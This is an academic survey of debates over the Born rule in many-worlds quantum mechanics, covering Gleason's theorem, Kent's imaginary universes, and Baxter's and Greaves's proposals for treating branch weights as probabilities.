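The stochastic theory is a many-worlds version of classical random dynamics. Instead of a coin that lands heads with probability 2/3, it describes a universe in which both results occur, with amplitudes of 2/3 and 1/3. Short's axioms give heads a probability of 2/3. Squaring the amplitudes and rescaling them would give 4/5, and this answer would change if the heads world then divided, as it does with Bob's fourth powers. So if Short's axioms are right, squaring the amplitude is not a general rule for branching universes. We square amplitudes in quantum mechanics because quantum evolution preserves the sum of their squares. The amplitude principle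 would then follow from the axioms and the physics.

The discrete theory creates a difficulty for the axioms. Suppose there is one copy each of worlds A and B, so each has a probability of 1/2. B then turns into one copy of B and one of C, while A stays the same. There are now three worlds with equal amplitudes, so each should have a probability of 1/3, but the third axiom requires A to keep its 1/2. Short points out that a similar argument rules out simple branch counting in quantum mechanics.

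We can assign probabilities in the discrete theory only if we give up one of the axioms. If we drop the first, B's probability can be divided equally between its two descendants, giving 1/2 for A and 1/4 for each descendant, but then two identical states can have different probabilities because their histories differ. If we drop the third, we can count copies, but then A's probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3 although nothing has happened in A.

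Many people would choose to count copies, since this universe contains a definite number of them and nothing else that could distinguish them. If they are right, the third axiom does not apply to every branching universe. The same question arose about Dr. Evil, whose confidence that he is on the moon should presumably fall if someone builds another duplicate. Short could treat his axioms as conditions for a natural rule and accept that some universes have no such rule. But then an Everettian still has to explain why probability must not flow to new copies in a quantum universe. Short doubts that any set of requirements could be completely compelling. Like Sebens and Carroll, he faces the objection that nothing ever picks a world at random.

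### What Gleason's theorem adds

Short compares the state of a universe before and after a change. The mathematician Andrew Gleason instead compared different measurements on the same quantum system, in a theorem that he published in 1957. Suppose we give every possible result of every ideal measurement a number from 0 to 1, so that the numbers for the results of any one measurement add up to 1. Suppose also that a result gets the same number whatever the other possible results of the measurement are. This second condition is called noncontextuality. Gleason proved that if some measurement on the system has at least three distinct results, all the numbers must come from a density matrix ρ by the formula

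probability of a result = Tr(ρP),

where P is the mathematical operation that picks out the component with that result and Tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. The theorem does not determine which density matrix to use. To get squared moduli from a given wave function, we have to add that a test for that wave function is certain to succeed.

An example shows how much noncontextuality excludes. Suppose a measurement has three possible results, A, B and C, each with an amplitude of √(1/3). Another measurement also has A as a possible result, but replaces B and C with two combinations of them, (B + C)/√2 and (B − C)/√2. The amplitudes of these combinations are √(2/3) and 0. Under the rule of squares, A has a probability of 1/3 in both measurements. If we count results with nonzero amplitudes, A has 1/3 in the first measurement and 1/2 in the second. Rescaled fourth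 powers give 1/3 and then 1/5. For a general power k of the weight, the second value is

(1/3)ᵏ / [(1/3)ᵏ + (2/3)ᵏ] = 1/(1 + 2ᵏ),

which equals 1/3 only when k = 1.

Gleason's theorem therefore excludes all of Bob's rules without assuming that probability is continuous or depends only on amplitude. But it assumes that there are probabilities to assign, so it doesn't help with the incoherence problem. It also doesn't apply to the spin of Alice's atom alone, because any measurement of that spin has only two possible results. One has to apply it to a larger system, such as the atom together with her device.

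For an Everettian, noncontextuality is the assumption that most needs defending. The two measurements in the example produce different branches, and someone who counts branches will see no reason to give A the same credence in both. Deutsch and Wallace argue for a similar kind of indifference. If their arguments fail, an Everettian cannot use Gleason's theorem instead.

Noncontextuality makes sense outside quantum mechanics. The probability that a die lands on six shouldn't depend on whether someone reports the other five faces separately or as "not six". But for a die, this condition allows any probabilities, fair or loaded. It leads to the Born rule only because two quantum measurements can share one outcome and differ in the others. As with Short's axioms, a fairly general condition gives squared amplitudes when combined with facts about quantum mechanics.

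### Could the weights be mere decoration?

A rule can be elegant, consistent and unique without giving anyone a reason to follow it. Kent (2009), in *One world versus many*, illustrates this with several imaginary universes. Each contains a machine with a red button. Each press replaces the universe with successors that are identical except for a new number, 0 or 1, on the machine's tape. Kent suggests imagining that advanced beings run these universes as simulations.

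In the weightless version, there is one successor for each number and no fact about how much either weighs. The inhabitants mistakenly believe that the branches have weights, and estimate them from the frequencies on their own tapes. After N presses there are 2ᴺ branches, one for each possible sequence. People who have seen 90% zeros conclude that the 0 branches have a weight of 0.9. They know that other people have seen different frequencies, but by their own estimate those people's branches have almost no weight. Everyone therefore finds that the evidence supports their own mistaken theory.

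In a single world where no law governs the machine, an observer who saw 90% zeros would make a similar inference. Kent thinks any mistake there is subtler, because the observer's theory at least fits all the results that have occurred. In the many-worlds case, people use their estimates to dismiss results they know exist.

Kent then supposes that the simulators write numbers in the sky, p in the 0 universe and 1 − p in the other. These numbers obey the axioms of probability, but they have no other significance, and nobody has a reason to base beliefs or bets on them. The same could be true of branch weights in quantum mechanics.

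Two further universes show different ways a weight might matter. In one, the simulators make three identical successors with a 0 for every one with a 1. After many presses, almost all the simulations contain about 75% zeros, so a weight of 3/4 reflects what most inhabitants see. In the other, there is one successor of each kind, but people in the 0 universe feel everything three times as intensely. (They don't notice, because their memories become more intense as well.) It might then be right to care three times as much about the successor who gets a 0, giving that successor a weight of 3/4. But this weight is a very poor guide to what most people observe, because after 100 presses about 96% of the branches contain between 40 and 60 zeros, and fewer than one in 25,000 contain 70 or more.

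This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use Greaves's caring measure to explain laboratory frequencies. It also affects Khawaja's argument from pain, which is about how much successors matter, not where Alice should expect to find herself.

Kent's most complicated universe is relevant to arguments that only one rule will work. Its inhabitants want to value every successor universe equally, but they can't, because they don't know how many there will be. They do know that each universe has a number written in it, and that when a universe divides, its successors' numbers add up to the original. If they want to value each universe individually, but don't want an outcome's total value to depend on how many universes contain it, they have to use these numbers. Kent argues that this still gives them no good reason to treat the numbers as measures of importance.

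Kent's numbers add up in the same way as the amplitudes in Short's stochastic theory. Short could answer that a universe with a zero written in its sky still exists, whereas a world with zero amplitude doesn't. But this difference doesn't explain why a world with an amplitude of 0.9 should count for more than one with 0.1. Unlike Kent's numbers, quantum amplitudes also determine how components interfere, but once decoherence has separated the branches, interference between them has almost no effect on what happens inside each one. Khawaja quotes Vaidman's remark that a neutron with a tiny "measure of existence" moves just as any other neutron does.

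The comparison with Kent's last universe is also imperfect because its inhabitants have a better rule that they can't follow. They have a definite number of successors and would like to treat them equally. If Wallace is right, there is no true number of branches, so an Everettian who uses weights isn't giving up a better rule. That makes weights more attractive, but someone could also conclude that no rule is correct.

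### Universes without a wave function

A density matrix usually describes either one part of a larger system or a system whose wave function we don't know. *Density matrix realists* think that the basic state of the whole universe could be a density matrix, even though the universe isn't part of anything larger and has no hidden wave function. Every wave function has a corresponding density matrix, but some density matrices, called mixed states, have no corresponding wave function. *Decoherence, Branching, and the Born Rule in a Mixed-State Everettian Multiverse* points out that some proposals in quantum cosmology and quantum gravity give the universe a mixed state.

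A mixed state generally has no unique set of amplitudes. For example, an equal mixture of "up" and "down" has exactly the same density matrix as an equal mixture of "left" and "right". If the density matrix is all there is, neither description is the true one. Such a universe can still branch, because decoherence works in much the same way. But people there can't work out what to believe by squaring the amplitudes of the wave function, since the universe has no single wave function.

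The general principles for weighting branches carry over. Suppose Alice's device measures an atom's spin along a horizontal axis. The atom's state is an equal mixture of two states, one with spin down along a vertical axis and the other with spin down along the horizontal axis. The vertical state divides equally between the two readings, so it contributes 1/4 to each. The horizontal state contributes all of its 1/2 to "down". The total weight is therefore 1/4 for "up" and 3/4 for "down".

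To derive the corresponding credences, the same paper extends Sebens and Carroll's argument by adding three displays, each of which shows a special symbol in just one branch. Under one wiring, the "down" branch divides into three equal parts, with a different symbol in each. Under another, all three symbols appear together in the "up" branch. By the separability principle, Alice's credence in each symbol should be the same under both wirings, and so should her credence in "up". Under the second wiring, each symbol appears exactly when the result is "up", so her credence in each symbol must equal her credence in "up". All four branches under the first wiring must therefore have equal credence, which gives "up" 1/4 and "down" 3/4.

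This argument is open to the same doubts as the original, including whether Alice may ignore changes that create more copies of her, but it needs no new norm. McQueen and Vaidman's argument and Deutsch's also carry over, and Gleason's formula already uses a density matrix.

The primitive amplitude principle is harder to defend. If the density matrix only expressed Alice's ignorance of the true wave function, she could apply the principle to each candidate and average the results to get (1/2)(1/2) + (1/2)(0) = 1/4 for "up". But if the density matrix is fundamental, there is no true wave function, so she cannot reason this way. A defender could restate the principle in terms of the weights that a density matrix gives to branches, but would need to justify that extension. Alice could not find out by experiment which of the two universes she was in, since both theories make the same statistical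 predictions. Her credence in "up" should surely be 1/4 in either universe, but the original principle gives her that answer in only one of them.

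## Can the Born rule be added as a physical law or learned from experience?

An Everettian who gives up on deriving the Born rule could treat it as a physical law like F = ma. Physicists propose such a law without deducing it from a priori principles, test it, and keep it as long as it agrees with experiments. The Born rule could likewise be a contingent law of a many-worlds universe.

### A particular law and a general norm

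This proposal replaces the amplitude principle with a norm and a law. The norm is the Principal Principle, that credences should match known objective probabilities. The law is that in our universe, the objective probability of a result is the total weight of the branches in which it occurs. Only the law involves amplitudes, and nobody expects a law of nature to hold in most possible worlds, so the generality requirement gives no reason to reject the proposal. The proposal adds the link between branch weight and probability to the existing physics, whereas the argument that branch weight already plays the role of chance relies on finding the link there.

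Vaidman thinks every interpretation of quantum mechanics needs an extra postulate of this kind. In a collapse theory, the postulate concerns how the wave function changes. In the many-worlds interpretation, it belongs to the part of the theory that connects the wave function with what observers experience, and it gives the probability of finding oneself in a certain kind of world. Vaidman suggests that both experiments and the physical assumption that nobody can send signals faster than light can support this postulate.

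Assuming that instant signals are impossible rules out some alternatives to the rule of squares. Suppose Alice and Bob are far apart and share a single particle, with an amplitude of √(1/2) for being in each place. Under Vaidman's "Equal rule", which gives every world the same probability, Alice has a probability of 1/2 of finding the particle. Just before she looks, Bob can divide his part of the wave function into 100 parts and measure which of them contains the particle. Alice then finds it in only one of 101 worlds, so her probability drops to 1/101. With many particles, Bob could use this to send her a message instantly. A rule based on rescaled fourth powers of the amplitudes would also allow signals, since Bob's action would raise her probability from 1/2 to about 0.99. Under the rule of squares it stays at 1/2. The deterministic law doesn't rule out these signals, because only people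 inside the worlds could send them, so the ban on them is a further assumption about our universe.

In *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate*, Tappenden says more directly that branch weight *is* objective probability. When a branch splits, the weights of the new branches add up to the original weight, and the probability of each new branch is its share of that weight. Tappenden treats this as a hypothesis about the world and uses a simplified Principal Principle to link it to belief. To explain what Alice could be uncertain about, Tappenden also suggests a substantial assumption about minds, that brains with the same conscious contents share a single mind, which divides only when their experiences start to differ.

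Adding the Born rule as a physical law leaves the equations unchanged, but anyone who does this can no longer say that many worlds is just quantum mechanics taken literally.

### What would the law be about?

Adlam and Barandes argue that the Born rule can't be added as a law to modern versions of many worlds, because the basic postulates contain nothing it could apply to. Those postulates describe only a universal wave function and how it evolves. Branches, measuring devices and observers emerge later, through decoherence, and Adlam and Barandes hold that an added axiom can't give such derived things new properties. For example, someone who has derived tables and chairs from a theory of chemistry can't add an axiom that they are yellow, because the chemistry has to determine their color.

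An Everettian could respond by making branches fundamental, but Adlam and Barandes give two reasons not to. First, one can write the same wave function as a sum of components in many ways, and Everettians rely on decoherence to single out the components that count as branches. Second, fundamental branches would add mathematical machinery that physicists would have to extend to quantum field theory, and many worlds would lose its main advantage over theories that add structure to pick out one actual world. They think adding a fundamental kind of chance would be no better, because the theory is deterministic.

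### Baxter's model

Baxter (2026), in *Does Probability Require a Single History?*, defends the added law against these objections. The paper dates from August 2026, with a revision in October. Its main idea is that probabilities can concern which record a future observer has, even if every record exists. For Alice's atom, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the construction goes as follows:

1. *Separate the existence of a record from having it.* In a collapse theory, "a record of 'up' will exist" and "Alice's record will be 'up'" are either both true or both false. In many worlds, it is certain that both records will exist, but each later Alice has only one of them.
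2. *List the later observers.* There is an Alice with a record of "up" and an Alice with a record of "down". These two form the sample space, the set over which the probabilities range.
3. *Define a variable.* Let X be the record that each later observer has. X equals "up" for one Alice and "down" for the other, and never has both values for the same Alice.
4. *Read off the weights.* The wave function already gives "up" a weight of 2/3 and "down" a weight of 1/3. If a stray photon divides the "up" branch, this adds no new record and leaves the total weight of "up" unchanged.
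5. *Postulate the law.* The objective probability that X = "up" is 2/3.

Only the last step adds anything to quantum mechanics, and Baxter doesn't claim to derive it.

Baxter illustrates the distinction in the first step with a card game in which the four aces are shuffled and dealt one each to four players. Someone is certain to get the ace of spades, but each player has only a 1/4 probability of getting it. Baxter admits that the comparison is imperfect, because the players are already four different people before the deal, whereas the later Alices both continue one earlier Alice. English has no good way for the earlier Alice to describe her situation. If she says "I will see 'up' with probability 2/3", it sounds as though only one of the later Alices will be her. Baxter proposes a new pronoun, "we-I", for a speaker who has several futures and will experience each separately.

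The philosopher Jeffrey Barrett has argued that, for such a speaker, each result should have probability 1 if both later Alices are her future selves, and probability 0 if neither is. Baxter replies that the probability of 1 applies to a different claim, that some future Alice will see "up". Baxter's reply to the second case is that both Alices can continue the earlier one without being strictly identical to her, because each has the same physical and psychological connections to her that a single survivor would have after a collapse.

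The comparison with collapse is central to Baxter's argument:

| | Collapse theory | Many worlds with the added law |
|---|---|---|
| What the probabilities range over | Possible states of the world after the measurement | Later observers |
| How many of these become actual | One | All |
| What the variable gives | The only record in that state | The record that observer has |
| Probability of "up" | 2/3, by postulate | 2/3, by postulate |

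A process that selects one result could follow any probabilities, so selection doesn't explain why the probability is 2/3. Collapse theorists postulate it. Baxter therefore agrees with Adlam and Barandes that a fraction of marbles or branches isn't automatically a probability, but argues that a law can make it one without a selection process.

Baxter answers the comparison with yellow tables in a similar way. Chemistry already determines a table's color, so an axiom about its color would be redundant or false. The deterministic law, by contrast, determines which records exist and how much weight they have, but leaves open whether the weights are probabilities, so the new postulate can't conflict with it. The vague boundaries of branches don't matter either. A chair still has mass, even though its mass is slightly vague because there is no exact fact about which particles at its surface belong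 to it.

This is a good answer to the comparison with tables, but the parity with collapse is less complete than Baxter suggests. In the collapse theory that Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber published in 1986, the wave function itself, the theory's basic ingredient, changes at random, so the probability law needn't refer to observers or records, whereas Baxter's law does. The textbook collapse rule has a similar defect, since it refers to measurements, but that defect is a large part of why people looked for alternatives such as many worlds. An Everettian can fall back on Vaidman's view that the law describes how experience relates to the physical world, rather than what happens in that world. Such a law would have to refer to observers, but it is also a stranger sort of law than F = ma.

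Collapse and many-worlds theories also differ in what would change if the law were false. If one collapse universe is governed by squared amplitudes and another by rescaled fourth powers, their frequencies will almost certainly differ. Two many-worlds universes with these laws would have the same branches, weights and records, and would differ only in which law holds. Someone who agrees with David Lewis that laws summarize what happens in a universe can't make sense of this difference, since both universes contain the same events. Someone who thinks of laws as basic facts can accept it, but might still wonder what this law does. Baxter would presumably answer that no collapse theorist has explained what objective chance is either. That is true, but a collapse theorist can at least point to a difference in what is likely to exist.

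### When "most branches" means most by count

Adlam and Barandes also consider an Everettian who relies on induction instead of a law, arguing that the Born rule will probably keep working because it has worked so far. They reply that induction requires the world to be suitably uniform. If there is only one world, nobody can prove that it is uniform in this way, but it might be, and science has to assume that it is. If there are many worlds, people with the same past will, between them, have every possible future. Adlam and Barandes conclude that, unless someone can postulate or derive the Born rule, it couldn't even be true that observers will typically see the same regularities as before.

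They consider stipulating that "we" are in a branch that obeys the Born rule and will continue to do so. But they argue that no observation could support this, because an observer faces the same futures whatever she has seen. The stipulation would also fit badly with how science works, because physicists rely on one another's results, and it is unclear why other people's experiments should be evidence about which branch an observer is in.

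Adlam and Barandes say that "only very rare branches" have the kind of uniformity that the Born rule requires. Baxter points out that this depends on how one measures rarity. Suppose each atom has a weight of 0.9 for "up" and 0.1 for "down", and consider the sequences in which between 85% and 95% of the readings are "up". As the number of atoms grows, these sequences' share of all possible sequences approaches 0, but their total weight approaches 1. With 100 atoms, only about one sequence in four trillion falls in this range, yet together those sequences have about 94% of the weight.

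So the branches that agree with the Born rule are a small fraction of all branches but carry most of the weight. They are a small fraction only when the weights are unequal. If "up" and "down" each have a weight of 1/2, counting sequences and adding up their weights give the same answer, and the great majority of sequences agree with the Born rule. Adlam and Barandes also cannot easily rely on a count, since they say elsewhere in the same paper that counting branches is not mathematically well defined.

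However, their argument doesn't need the claim about rarity. Alice has no reason to go by weight either until some law or principle connects the weights to what she should expect. Without one, she has no grounds for expecting the Born rule to continue, even if she has none for expecting it to fail. Baxter accepts this and agrees that induction would have no support without a probability law. Experience can't replace the postulate, though it might still confirm it.

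Past coin tosses are informative only to someone who doesn't already know the coin's chances. Similarly, Alice's records could be useful if she doesn't know the weights, or doesn't know which law connects weights with probability. This weakens the complaint that an observer's past makes no difference to her possible futures.

### Confirming weights from data

Greaves, in *On the Everettian epistemic problem*, asks how Alice's results could count in favor of many worlds when the theory implies that every other set of results occurs too. Greaves and Myrvold (2008), in *Everett and evidence*, require an answer that doesn't assume many worlds is true, because the evidence for quantum mechanics is what is in question. According to the abstract of a talk on their joint work, *Solution(?) to the Everettian Evidential Problem* (2007), they take Leonard Savage and Bruno de Finetti's theory of rational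 choice, which doesn't depend on any particular physics, and apply it to someone who isn't sure whether the universe branches.

In Greaves's version, Alice divides her credence among theories. She then divides her credence in each theory among possible futures according to their chances, or, if it is a branching theory, among coexisting futures according to their weights. Greaves calls the resulting numbers "quasi-credences", because in the branching case they may be only a caring measure. When Alice sees a result, she drops every future that doesn't contain it and rescales the rest.

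Suppose Alice is equally confident of two many-worlds hypotheses. One gives "up" a weight of 0.9 for each atom, and the other gives it 0.5. She measures ten atoms and gets nine "ups" followed by one "down". This sequence has a weight of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039, under the first hypothesis, and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, under the second. Her credence in the first hypothesis should rise from 50% to about 97.5%, just as it would if the weights were chances. Both hypotheses imply that somebody gets this sequence, but as Baxter says, an observer's evidence is the sequence she records, not the fact that it exists somewhere.

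If the link between weight and probability is itself a law, the same method can test rival laws. Suppose Alice knows that "up" has a weight of 2/3 and measures "up" for 600 of 900 atoms. Her sequence is about 10¹⁹ times as probable under a law of squares as under a law of rescaled fourth powers. Assuming the Principal Principle, the complaint that nobody could test conflicting rules of belief therefore doesn't apply to rules that scientists propose as laws. Dawid and Thébault (2014) draw a related contrast between Greaves and Myrvold, who get the Born rule from data, and Deutsch and Wallace.

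Greaves points out that this depends on what can count as a state in Savage's theory. States are the alternatives over which a person spreads her probabilities when she compares her options. In a single world, they are the things she is uncertain about. For the method to work in many worlds, they must include separate futures that Alice knows will all occur. Greaves writes that if treating these futures as states is indefensible, "the Everett interpretation is sunk", and concedes that she has no knock-down argument for doing so. Baxter's law avoids this step by assigning probabilities to future records directly, but it postulates what Greaves tries to support.

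### Can Alice learn about the world by finding out where she is?

Adlam argued in 2014 that no result could confirm many worlds over another theory that also allows that result. If the universe branches, an observer who sees a result learns only which branch she is in. According to the Relevance-Limiting Thesis, a person who learns only where she is should never change her credences about the world as a whole.

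The thesis sounds reasonable for someone who already knows every physical fact, but it has odd consequences for people who don't. Suppose 1,000 people wake up in sealed rooms. Under one theory, 900 of the rooms have red walls, and under another, 100 do. Both theories imply that some people will see red walls. A woman who sees red walls has learned only that she is in one of the red rooms, so if the thesis is right, she shouldn't favor the first theory. Most people would think she should.

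Adlam supports the thesis by arguing that the alternatives lead to absurd results. Suppose Alice has a credence of 1% that the number of copies of her brain is about to double repeatedly. If every copy gets as much credence as the original had, then after ten doublings there are 1,024 copies, and her credence in the hypothesis rises to 1,024/(1,024 + 99), or about 91%, without any evidence. Adlam claims that the rule Greaves needs has the same fault. But under that rule the credence in each branch is proportional to its weight, and when a branch divides, its successors' weights add up to its own, so Alice's total credence in the hypothesis stays at 1% however often she branches.

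Another of Adlam's arguments concerns what makes an observer a fair sample. She borrows an example from the philosopher John Leslie in which 100 women are split into groups of 95 and 5, and a coin toss decides which group to call "Heads". If you learn that one of them, Liz, is in Heads, you should be 95% confident that Heads is the larger group. But you learn nothing from being told that one of the women in Heads is in Heads. Adlam argues that evidence in many worlds is equally uninformative if we can pick out an observer only as the one who sees a certain result.

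That is a real difficulty for views on which Alice is already two people before the measurement, but it is less serious once the universe has branched. An Alice who hasn't yet looked at the result can think of herself as the person having *this* thought, and Adlam accepts that such a thought has a definite location in a particular branch. In that respect she is like Liz. But she has nothing like the coin toss, which made Liz's membership of Heads informative, so an Everettian has to use the law instead.

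Adlam also objects to basing confirmation on decision theory. Such arguments show at most that Alice should *act* as if she had certain beliefs, not that she should hold them, let alone that holding them is a good way to find out the truth. Scientists want to know whether quantum mechanics is true, and they might not learn that from the best betting policy. The objection counts against Greaves's version more than Baxter's, because Baxter gets the probabilities from a physical hypothesis and not from preferences.

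### Luck and explanation

Adlam has a further worry about both versions. If the frequencies in our branch match the weights, she says this is "purely a matter of good luck", because the weights did nothing to make us see these results rather than others. Tappenden replies that if weight is objective probability, branches with the right frequencies have by far the highest probability, so no luck is involved. Physicists in branches with the wrong frequencies should conclude that their evidence counts against quantum mechanics, just as unlucky physicists in a single world should.

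Scientists often accept a theory because it best explains the data, but Adlam and Barandes argue that a rule that simply associates what we see with high weights doesn't seem to explain anything. If that is the best explanation available, they say, we should look for a better theory instead of believing this one. Baxter answers that a law can explain statistics by making them probable, even if nobody can explain the law. A collapse theorist who says that each result occurs with its Born probability is also only stating a law.

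Baxter is right that both laws are unexplained, but they may not explain the data equally well. The collapse law helps to explain why the world contains about 600 readings of "up" rather than 720. In the many-worlds interpretation both records exist, so its law can explain only why an observer should have expected to have the record with about 600. Whether that counts as explaining the data depends on whether the data are facts about the world or about the observer's place in it.

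People in Kent's weightless universe, from *One world versus many*, mistakenly infer weights from frequencies, and Greaves and Myrvold's method can't detect the mistake. The hypothesis that weights have no significance doesn't give any sequence a probability, so no data can count for or against it. Duhamel and Raymond-Robichaud (2011), in *Guildenstern and Rosencrantz in Quantumland*, reply that Kent's worries about many worlds also apply to theories with one world. They seem to be right in this case. The hypothesis that a single world follows no law doesn't give its results probabilities either, and scientists set it aside before they begin rather than refuting it by experiment.
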